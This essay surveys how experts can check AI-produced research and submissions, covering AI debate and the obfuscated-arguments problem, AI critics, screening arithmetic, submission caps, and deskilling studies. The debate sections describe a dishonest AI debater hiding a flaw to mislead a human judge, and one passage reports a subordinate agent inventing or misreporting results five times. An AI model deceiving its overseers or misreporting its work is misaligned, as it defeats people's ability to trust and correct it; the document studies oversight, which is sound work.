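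Epoch also graded AI on tasks its staff regularly do, such as planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65% on average by the standards Epoch applies to people. Such evaluations take more work than ordinary benchmarks, whose answers a program can usually mark.

Outside machine learning, some scientists already have more ideas than they can test. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. The study came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech,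 and it relied on scientists' own estimates.

Many of the hypotheses in a longer backlog may be good, so the backlog isn't necessarily a refutation burden. But a laboratory can test only some of them, and someone has to choose which. A scientist who saves seven hours on reading and writing could use that time to choose, but the larger number of growing backlogs suggests that for many scientists the time saved is not enough.

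### Long arguments with one hidden flaw

An expert who can't check an argument alone might get help from a second AI system. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge, who may know much less than they do. If one makes a false claim, the other has a reason to expose it. The debaters gradually narrow the dispute to a single point that the judge can settle.

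In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), people answered questions about stories they had not read. They answered 88% correctly after a debate between two language models that had access to the story, compared with 60% without a debate. The models could support their claims with quotations, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real. Debate is easier when a single passage can settle the dispute.

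*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a harder case called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater gives a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate. The honest debater may know for other reasons that the conclusion is false and still be unable to point to the bad step.

For example, a computer can quickly show that a number of several hundred digits is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose the judge doesn't understand that test. The dishonest debater insists that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into a hundred ranges, and claims that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false. Finding out which would require knowing roughly where a factor lies, and for a large enough number nobody can work that out in a reasonable time.

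Random checking is unlikely to find a single error in a long argument. If one step in a hundred is wrong, a judge who checks five at random has a 5% chance of finding it and would need to check 90 for a 90% chance. If ten steps were wrong, checking five would find at least one of them 42% of the time, so sampling works much better when an argument has many errors.

When a debater makes a long argument and the opponent can't point to an error, the judge can't tell whether the argument is correct or has a hidden flaw. If the judge rejected every argument that the opponent said was flawed, long arguments that are correct would be rejected too, because an opponent can make that claim about any argument. Accepting every argument in which nobody finds a flaw would let the dishonest debater win.

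Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI system, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then disputes one of these estimates, saying whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the disputed claim until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

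In this version, the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. If an argument has a hundred steps and neither system can identify the false one, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true. The prover needs to show that one of these estimates is badly wrong, but it can't locate the flaw either. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being right, so the judge has no reason to accept it.

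Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest system can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The most important assumption is that a true claim has a *stable* argument, one in which small changes in the probabilities of the steps barely change the probability of the conclusion. The judge also has to be right about the small claims at the end, and training has to produce systems that play the game well.

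Stability is a demanding condition, and a proof with a hundred steps that all have to hold doesn't meet it. Even if every step were true, an estimator that gave each one a 99% probability would again put the whole proof at 37%, and the honest prover would struggle to show that 99% should have been 100%. A claim supported by several separate lines of evidence is more stable, because a small doubt about any one of them doesn't overturn it. The theorem is about an idealised game and doesn't establish how many real research questions have stable arguments. Lean works best on fragile chains of reasoning, since it checks every step, but most empirical research can't be written in Lean.

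### AI critics

Debate is still mostly a proposal, but AI critics of the kind Jan Leike described are already in use. They point out possible errors for people to judge.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it reported some bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

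Errors in scientific papers were harder to find. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son and colleagues (2025) collected 83 papers with 91 errors that had led to a correction or retraction. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched one of them. Some of its other reports may have described real errors that nobody had recorded, so fewer than 93.9% may have been false alarms.

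Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in published AI papers. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263 (83%), most of them fairly minor. This result, from the end of the year, looks much better than Son and colleagues' earlier one, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because these experts judged each report on its merits, while Son and colleagues looked for matches with known serious errors.

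The share of correct reports largely determines how much time a critic saves an expert. Assuming the expert needs ten minutes to judge each report, finding one real error takes about 164 minutes when 6.1% of reports are correct, and about 12 minutes when 83% are. This calculation leaves out errors that the critic misses. An expert who has to be sure that a paper contains no serious error still has to read it.

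The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 could consult several AI reviewers. The reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, including the hand-picked traits. But it listed the worst faults alongside many small ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding qualifications to their papers. One outside AI reviewer was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

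Both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the built-in reviewer recognises good work. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To find out, researchers would have to give it both good and bad papers and count how many good ones it rejected.

AI checking did work well on one narrower task. Five times, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and each time the agent in charge caught the error before it reached the final papers. The agent in charge had instructions to double-check the others' work and access to the files that would reveal a discrepancy.

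### Where specialists are still needed

*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano 2026), an essay on teaching mathematics, distinguishes checks that take little effort and are limited in scope from checks that take nearly as much skill as doing the work. Research made by AI requires both kinds, often for the same result.

| What has to be established | Who or what can establish it |
|---|---|
| Each step of a formal proof follows from the last | Lean, with no specialist in the subject |
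| The formal statement says what the paper claims | Someone who knows both Lean and the subject |
| A proof without code is right | A specialist, unless AI can translate the proof into Lean |
| An experimental gain is more than luck | Repeated runs, and someone with access to the full record |
| The conclusion follows from the experiments | A specialist, with AI critics to suggest faults |
| The idea is new and worth pursuing | Specialists who know the earlier work |

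Mathematicians may be able to leave more line-by-line checking to computers as AI gets better at writing Lean code. They will still have to read definitions, but a definition that many results share needs careful checking only once. Human experts have already checked Mathlib's definitions carefully, which is one reason a theorem stated entirely in Mathlib's terms is much easier to trust than one that depends on thousands of lines of new code.

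Some checks on experiments could also become routine. Epoch's researchers had to discover that the models had chosen the luckiest of several similar runs. A laboratory could repeat the winning method several times with new random settings, since a lucky score is unlikely to recur, and AI agents can already do the engineering. But repeat runs would not have revealed that Astra's method came from an existing paper, or that six failed attempts were too few to show that no alarm could work. In both cases the reviewers already knew the subject well.

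## Sorting submissions without refuting each one

Experts who receive more submissions than they can verify usually screen them first and fully check only the promising ones, so most bad submissions never get a refutation.

Large AI conferences mostly don't screen submissions before full review. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates that reviewers for NeurIPS spent about 184,000 hours on the 30,709 papers it received in 2026, assuming each paper got three reviews of two hours each. Three-quarters of those hours went to papers the conference rejected.

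### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose experts receive 100 submissions, five of them are good, and a full check takes two hours per submission. Checking them all takes 200 hours. Screening each one for five minutes takes about 8 hours in total. If the screen passes 80% of the good submissions and 10% of the bad ones, four good submissions and an average of 9.5 bad ones get a full check, which takes another 27 hours. The total is about 35 hours, and the experts lose one good submission.

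The saving depends on what arrives and on how well the screen works.

| Situation | Good submissions found | Total hours | Hours per good submission found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 100 | 5 of 5 | 200 | 40 |
| Screen first | 4 of 5 | 35 | 9 |
| Screen first, 400 submissions with the same 5 good | 4 of 5 | 120 | 30 |
| Screen first, half of the 100 are good | 40 of 50 | 98 | 2.5 |
| Screen first, but half of the bad ones pass | 4 of 5 | 111 | 28 |

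Screening helps most when good submissions are rare. When half are good, the same screen saves only about half the time and loses ten good submissions. This is one reason screening could do little for curl in 2026, when most reports described a real fault.

Arbuzov and colleagues propose a similar system for conferences. An AI system would first reject the least finished fifth of submissions. Submitters would then rank short summaries of other people's remaining papers, ten at a time, and only the best 30% of all submissions would get three full reviews. In a simulation, this took 3.4 hours per submission instead of six. It also accepted 95.5% of the papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% in quality, compared with 74% under the present system. However, the simulation assumes that ranking summaries is as accurate as full review, and nobody has measured whether it is. Papers eliminated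 before the final stage would also get no written reviews.

### How much screening can add

You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, works out how much a team can learn by screening many items and verifying a few. Some items are *informative*, which means that a full check of them would teach the team something, and the rest are not. The approximate gain is:

gain ≈ I × B × (p + c × √(J × K ÷ B))

- **gain** is how much the team learns, in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely.
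- **I** is the number of bits the team learns by verifying one informative item.
- **B** is the number of items it verifies.
- **K** is the number of items it screens.
- **p** is the prevalence, the share of all items that are informative.
- **J** is the screening quality, measured as the number of bits the screen reveals about whether an item is informative. A useless screen has a J of zero.
- **c** is a number that depends on how the screening scores are distributed, among other things, and is never more than about 0.59.

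The part in brackets is the share of verified items that are informative. Picking items at random would give a share of p, and screening adds the rest.

Suppose a team screens 1,000 items and verifies 100. Assume that 5% of all items are informative and that J is 0.001. A screen this weak would rank an informative item above an uninformative one only about 55% of the time. Verifying 100 items at random would find five informative ones. With c at its maximum, the informative share of the verified items rises to 0.05 + 0.59 × √0.01, or about 11%, so the team finds up to 11, for a gain of up to 11 bits if each is worth one bit. That is fewer than the 100 items verified and the 50 informative items available. Screening 4,000 items instead would double screening's contribution and raise the maximum to about 17.

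Most screens fall short of the maximum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the team in the example finds six or seven informative items, and screening 4,000 instead of 1,000 adds less than one.

A team that verifies only its top candidates gains little from a larger pool if the new top candidates look barely better than the old ones, and much more if a few submissions stand out clearly. Which of these happens depends on the tail of the distribution. Men's heights follow a bell curve, which has thin tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare. The tallest of 1,000 men is typically about 23 cm above average and the tallest of a million about 34 cm, only 11 cm more. Wealth has a heavy tail, and the richest of a million people may be a hundred times as rich as the richest of a thousand.

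The formula is less useful for strong screens. The five-minute screen in the first example has a J of about 0.09. With that value, the formula would allow seven good submissions among the 13.5 that pass, but there are only five.

### Submitters who learn what passes

You's results assume that nobody is trying to beat the screen, though the paper acknowledges that people can design submissions to look true. Someone whose bad submission has a 10% chance of passing can revise it and try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes is 41%.

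Even honest submitters can weaken a screen by using AI to polish their papers. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) presents a mathematical model of peer review in which, once AI passes a certain level, verified knowledge stops growing and can decline even if editors make the best possible decisions.

*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) raises the same problem for conferences that try to filter out AI-generated papers, since submitters can train their systems to meet any fixed criteria. The chairs would also have to judge thousands of flagged papers. A screen based on something that takes knowledge to produce would stay effective longer than one based on style, but someone would have to keep checking that it still works.

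### What a false rejection costs

The formula also leaves out the harm done by a *false rejection*, the rejection of a good submission. In the first example, the experts saved 165 hours and lost one good submission, so screening was worthwhile only if that submission was worth less than 165 hours of their time. A corrected spelling mistake is worth a few minutes. A report of a flaw that lets attackers run their own code on users' computers could easily be worth more than 165 hours, because the flaw stays in the software until someone else reports or exploits it. A rejected paper falls in between, since its authors can send it to another conference but may lose months.

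The same project may therefore need a strict screen for documentation changes and a lenient one for security reports.

False rejections are also hard to notice. The experts in the example reject about 86 submissions, one of which is good. If they spend 20 hours fully checking ten of the rejected submissions, chosen at random, they have about a 12% chance of finding the good one. They would need to repeat this over many batches to learn how often their screen rejects good submissions.

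### Moving the cost back to submitters

Projects and publishers can also make it harder to submit. Asking people to be honest about AI use did not work for curl, so most alternatives require more effort than ticking a box.

| Measure | What the submitter must provide | How people can get round it | Who may be wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit or fee | Money | Pay it | People with little money |
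| Cap on submissions | A choice of their best work | Use other accounts or let co-authors submit | People with many good submissions |
| Endorsement or track record | Someone's trust, or past successes | Find a careless endorser | Newcomers |
| Required reproduction | A working demonstration | Have AI write it | People who found a real fault but can't trigger it reliably |
| Penalty | Future access, if caught | Open a new account | People punished by mistake |

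A refundable deposit costs careful people less than careless ones. If a project keeps a $50 deposit whenever a report is bad, someone who is right 80% of the time loses $10 per report on average, while someone who is right 2% of the time loses $49. But people still need to have $50 to spare and to trust the project's judgment.

An ordinary fee is simpler, but everyone has to pay it. *The Price of Submission* (2026) found that 113 of the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept unsolicited papers charge a submission fee. Nobody knows whether the fees stop weak papers or just send them to other journals.

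Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, compares submission fees with caps on how many papers an author can submit. A cap makes authors choose among their own papers, which they seem to do well. Lawford cites a study in which authors' rankings of their own papers at a machine-learning conference predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Authors are much worse at judging whether a paper will be accepted. In another survey, they typically gave their papers a 70% chance, when about 25% were accepted.

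Suppose the quality of each paper is a random number between 0 and 1. An author who has ten papers and may submit only two will submit the best two, whose quality will average 0.86. If AI helps the author write 20 papers of similar quality, the average rises to 0.93 and the reviewers' load stays the same. A journal that charged a fee instead would have to raise it as papers became more plentiful to keep the load equally low. In Lawford's model, if the fee deters half the authors twice as strongly as the rest, those authors stop submitting once everyone has eight papers. The advantage of a fee is that an author with five excellent papers can submit all five.

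arXiv introduced a cap on 1 October 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced a limit of two submissions per person per month and called it a stopgap. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, almost double the number two years earlier, and these had led to nearly 9,000 support requests. In October it received about 42,000 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

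October has one more day than September, so if the two counts are comparable, submissions stayed at about 1,350 a day. The cap did not reduce submissions. It may have slightly slowed their growth, which had been about 3% a month, but one month is too short to tell.

The arXiv cap on submissions applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. If a cap counted every author, *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) suggests that research teams would remove minor authors' names from a paper instead of withholding it, though it offers no direct evidence. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that a cap is useless without identity checks, because people can open more accounts.

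Conferences have mostly set their caps on submissions per author too high to matter. ICLR will allow 20 papers per author in 2027, but Arbuzov and colleagues point out that fewer than 0.2% of its authors exceeded that number in the previous cycle. In their simulation, a limit of two papers per lead author saved 24% of reviewing hours but kept out about 6% of the best papers.

In January 2026, arXiv began requiring first-time submitters to be endorsed by an established author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Previously, an email address from a research institution had been enough. The rule targets fraudulent papers, but arXiv's total still reached a record that September.

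Some software projects use a similar system called Vouch. A contributor needs someone to vouch for them before submitting code, and projects can share their lists of trusted people, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. Sharing saves a good contributor from earning trust again at every project, but it also spreads any mistake in a list to the projects that share it.

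The experience of Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, shows that a reputation rule may do little to reduce the workload. Its security team received more than 30 reports between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026, more than it could handle. The project announced in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) that it would require a minimum reputation score on HackerOne, the reporting site that curl also uses. At first, new researchers could still send a few reports, but from 19 February they had to contact the team through a chat service instead.

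In March the team received 65 reports, about twice as many as in the month before the rule. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports Node.js, links the increase to AI scanning tools. The project had also stopped paying rewards during those months because the fund behind them had run out of money. The number of reports might have risen further without the rule. Their average quality may have improved, but the Foundation gives no figures comparing quality before and after the rule.

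A reputation rule also can't stop people with good records from using the same tools. The OpenJS Foundation (2026) noted in its first-quarter report that many submissions were very similar, and that most described bugs worth fixing but not vulnerabilities. The head of Node.js security proposed handling them in public, since anyone with a capable AI model could find the same bugs.

Node.js now asks people who report a fault to demonstrate it in JavaScript. Some had used Python or another language, so volunteers had to translate the code before they could assess the report. The rule leaves that work to the reporter. It probably does more to save volunteers time than to keep out AI-written reports, because AI can write the demonstration too.

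**Penalties.** arXiv can suspend authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what AI wrote. Examples include references to nonexistent papers and instructions from the AI left in the text (CERN Courier, 2026). This high standard of proof protects careful authors, but it mostly catches people too careless to remove the evidence. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts supported the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale. Court sanctions are limited in the same way, because courts can only punish errors that somebody has found.

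### Newcomers and non-native speakers

Rules based on past success restrict newcomers by design. ICLR's rules for 2027 limit authors who have never published at a major venue to one paper without a co-author qualified to review. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, the newest authors made up 29% of all authors but led 76% of the papers this rule blocked. The blocked papers were about as good as the rest. Past acceptance was a poor guide to ability because the reviews that decided it were unreliable. The rule saved only about 4% of reviewing hours.

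Open-source projects could lose more from such rules than a count of the blocked changes would show. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of the changes. Blocking them all would save little work and exclude nearly half of the contributors. In another study they cite, about 30% of people whose contributions had been rejected said the rejection had discouraged them.

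Robles and German found six projects, including Firefox, that reserve easy tasks for newcomers. According to Hora and colleagues, the Vitest project, which develops a testing tool, labels submissions that look fully automated and closes them after three days unless a real person responds. A newcomer can pass that test with one honest reply, though an AI agent could learn to write a reply that passes.

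Screening for signs of AI writing puts non-native English speakers at greater risk of rejection. Many researchers use AI to translate or polish work that is entirely their own, and a screener who treats polished AI prose as a warning sign will reject some of it. Robles and German found that several scientific software projects, including NumPy and SciPy, accept code written with AI but forbid AI-written bug reports. This probably saves maintainers from reading much padding, but it makes reporting a real bug harder for someone who relies on AI to write in English. Letting people write in their own language and then translating their reports would avoid most of the problem.

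### AI as the first reader

An AI system can screen every submission without using any expert time. GitHub notes that maintainers already use AI to find duplicate reports. Node.js uses an AI system to compare each security report with past reports and with the project's definition of a vulnerability, and then to give a confidence score to the person who decides. Node.js has not published the system's error rates.

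Better measurements come from mathematics. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested AI screeners on proofs already known to be right or wrong. They measured how many wrong proofs a screener could reject while rejecting no more than 5% of the right ones. The simplest method asked a model for many verdicts on the same proof and counted the votes. Their own method had the model divide the proof into parts, look for specific errors in each, and check whether each suspected error was real and serious. They also trained a version of the model to do this last step better.

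| Wrong proofs rejected, with at most 5% false rejections | Counting votes | Looking for specific errors | The same, with a trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Research problems | 36% | 58% | 62% |

These results are for gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model that Nie and colleagues chose in order to imitate problems too hard for the screener to solve. The best current models would probably do better. But Nie and colleagues set the cut-off between passing and rejecting using proofs they already knew to be correct or incorrect. An editor would have to choose the cut-off in advance and might reject more good work than intended.

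Nie and colleagues also give a formula for how many submissions experts must check to find one good one:

checks per good submission found = 1 + (1 − p) × (1 − R) ÷ (p × (1 − F))

Here p is the share of submissions that are good, R is the share of bad ones that the screener rejects, and F is the share of good ones that it rejects. If 5% of submissions are good and there is no screen, experts need 20 checks to find each good one. If the trained checker screens them as well as it did research problems, experts need about 8.5. For the original 100 submissions, they would spend roughly 81 hours on full checks instead of 200, and would lose about one good submission in every four batches. The five-minute human screen needed 35 hours but lost one in every batch, so the AI screen would suit security reports better and the human one would suit minor changes.

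An AI screener may also make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the submission. Two readers who each miss 20% of errors together miss only 4% if they err independently, but still miss 20% if they overlook exactly the same errors. Nie and colleagues saw a sign of this when they asked one model for more and more verdicts on the same proofs. The results improved at first and then levelled off, because the model kept making the same mistakes.

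The risk is greater when authors can use the screener themselves. If an author revises a paper until an AI model approves it, any errors left are ones that the model can't detect. A conference that screens with the same model will then pass every such paper. Keeping the choice of model secret would help, as would using models from different companies, though models trained on similar data may still miss some of the same errors.

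A different method can find errors that the writer's own checks missed. Nie and colleagues ran their system on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and in each one found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked.

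## Whether the supply of experts is shrinking

Screening saves experts' time, but someone still has to do the full checks that follow. Some researchers worry that too few people will be able to. The argument runs in five steps:

1. Refuting AI's errors uses up experts' time.
2. The overload drives some experts out.
3. Defensive rules and automation keep newcomers from learning the work.
4. People will need that expertise to oversee later AI systems.
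5. Nothing replaces the missing experts.

Someone who gave each step an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, should give the whole argument only a 33% chance.

Cases ranging from curl to the courts show that refuting errors takes time, but the evidence that overload drives experts out is much weaker. Surveys of open-source maintainers have not shown mass departures since AI slop surged. It is also unclear how much defensive rules harm newcomers. One-time contributors had less success in 2025 than expected, but nobody has followed those who were rejected to see who would have become a maintainer.

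Automation could keep newcomers from learning even if AI made no errors. A coding assistant that was always right would give experts nothing to refute, but it would leave junior programmers with less code to write and fewer bugs to fix. AI's errors may even help preserve skill, since a maintainer who refutes a false report gets practice reading code. More accurate AI could therefore ease the overload on experts but worsen the loss of practice.

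### Why automation could outrun checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) divides work into four zones, based on the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. In its model, the cost of automation falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and recorded knowledge accumulates. The cost of verification falls slowly because it depends on human time, experience and how long people must wait to see whether a decision worked.

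| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the model, the runaway risk zone grows. Companies keep deploying AI there because they collect the gains, while other people bear much of the harm from unverified work.

Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of verifiers to shrink for two reasons. They call the first the "Missing Junior Loop". People become experts by doing routine work for years, so a firm that automates its entry-level jobs also stops producing future verifiers. The second is the "Codifier's Curse". When a senior lawyer corrects an AI system's drafts, the corrections become training data for the system that may replace the lawyer.

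These results are theoretical and depend on verification staying expensive. In mathematics it has become cheaper, since a computer can now check a proof written in Lean. Catalini and colleagues also think the outcome is avoidable, partly because AI could give people simulated practice that makes them experts sooner.

Cao describes another way for markets to drive out people who spend years learning. A buyer will inspect work closely only if

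chance that inspection tells the two kinds of work apart × difference in their value ≥ cost of inspection

Suppose work by someone with long training is worth $300, a plausible imitation is worth $100, and an inspection costs $80. If inspection works half the time, its expected gain is $100, so buyers inspect. If better AI writing cuts the success rate to 30%, the expected gain falls to $60 and buyers stop inspecting. They then pay the average value of the work, which is $200 if half of it is imitation. Trained people whose costs are $220 lose money and leave. Once trained people produce only a quarter of the work, the average falls to $150 and more of them leave.

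Cao points out that making AI models more helpful and honest doesn't solve this problem, because a model that avoids obvious mistakes is harder to tell from a careful person. The harm comes from competition rather than from time spent refuting errors, and it occurs only if AI's work is worth less than the expert work it imitates. If AI's work became just as good, buyers would lose nothing by not inspecting it, although fewer people would learn to judge it.

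### How a better checker can weaken its users

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. The organisation decides how much routine work to keep for people as practice, taking into account that it bears the loss from every error it misses and that unused skills fade. The table shows what happens when three checkers of different quality fail after working well for a long time.

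| Automated checker | Routine work kept as practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Stronger | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model with chosen parameters, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. They show how a sensible decision to practise less can leave people unprepared. In the model, the skill that full practice maintains would raise detection from 53% to 87% alongside the weaker checker. Alongside the stronger one, it would raise detection only from 99.3% to 99.9%, too little to justify the practice. When the stronger checker fails, the staff do little better than people untrained in the task, who would detect 12.6% of errors.

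The stronger checker is still better on average. If each checker is not working a fifth of the time, the organisation with the stronger one misses 8.8% of errors over the long run, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weaker one. But this assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. A software update that breaks the checker might also introduce errors, and an attacker would wait for the checker to fail.

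Retraining people after a failure can come too late. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1, skill falls by 10% each period without new training, and training started at the time of a failure first helps four periods later. An organisation that starts with exactly 1 drops to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training helps. To still have 1 in the last of those periods, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. With a delay of eight periods, it would need about 2.09.

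An organisation can also reduce the skill it needs to hold in reserve by postponing decisions, using a second checker, bringing in qualified people from outside or accepting more false alarms. If staff wrongly flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the organisation with the stronger checker detects 50.6% of errors at the first failure instead of 21.5%. The main result also holds only if people and the checker are substitutes. Some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable, which would give an organisation reason to maintain its experts' skill.

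### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known real-world evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

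The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the study was observational, and differences in the patients or the season could have caused the fall.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the published criticisms of the study. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though one might expect both to fall if the doctors had lost skill. However, advanced growths are rarer, so a study of this size could easily miss a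 fall in their detection.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors might be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two colleagues called their own study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. They added that if the deskilling effect is real, trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it for comparison may have become worse.

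A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
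|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss caused by the AI. Some of them also did very few examinations after the AI was removed.

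The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary. If so, the doctors may have been searching less carefully, rather than have forgotten how to search, and an organisation whose checker failed would recover faster than if it had to retrain its staff.

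One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre asked whether doctors' weaker unaided performance matters if they find more cancers with AI. It may not matter for the patient being examined, but it matters more if the doctor is supposed to notice when the AI is wrong.

### Learning a subject with AI

Experienced doctors can at least return to a skill they once had, but beginners who rely on AI may never acquire it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks as fast as they could, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

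The AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill most relevant to finding errors in AI-written code. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them more.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

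| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let AI take over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

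The groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn. The experiment also lasted only about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards. It still shows that finishing a task with AI is poor evidence that someone has learned from it.

AI improved learning in a larger experiment with students. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most AI users asked it to explain things. The 9% who only had it do the work submitted highly rated essays but had lost their advantage a week later.

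Differences in instructions and pay may explain part of the contrast between the two studies. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and asked them to work quickly, while Contractor and Reyes told students to learn and paid them based on how well they did. Most junior employees are under pressure to finish, so their situation is closer to the programmers'.

Longer studies in schools also show that how people use AI matters. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later unaided exam. A version that gave hints but did not give answers largely avoided the harm. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which those who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam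 scores. Students who used AI but took as long as the others scored the same.

The results for professionals are mixed. Contractor and Reyes report that in a trial with patent lawyers, an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Autor registered the trial as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* discusses a trial in which law students who used AI early in an assignment performed better later, after they had lost access to it.

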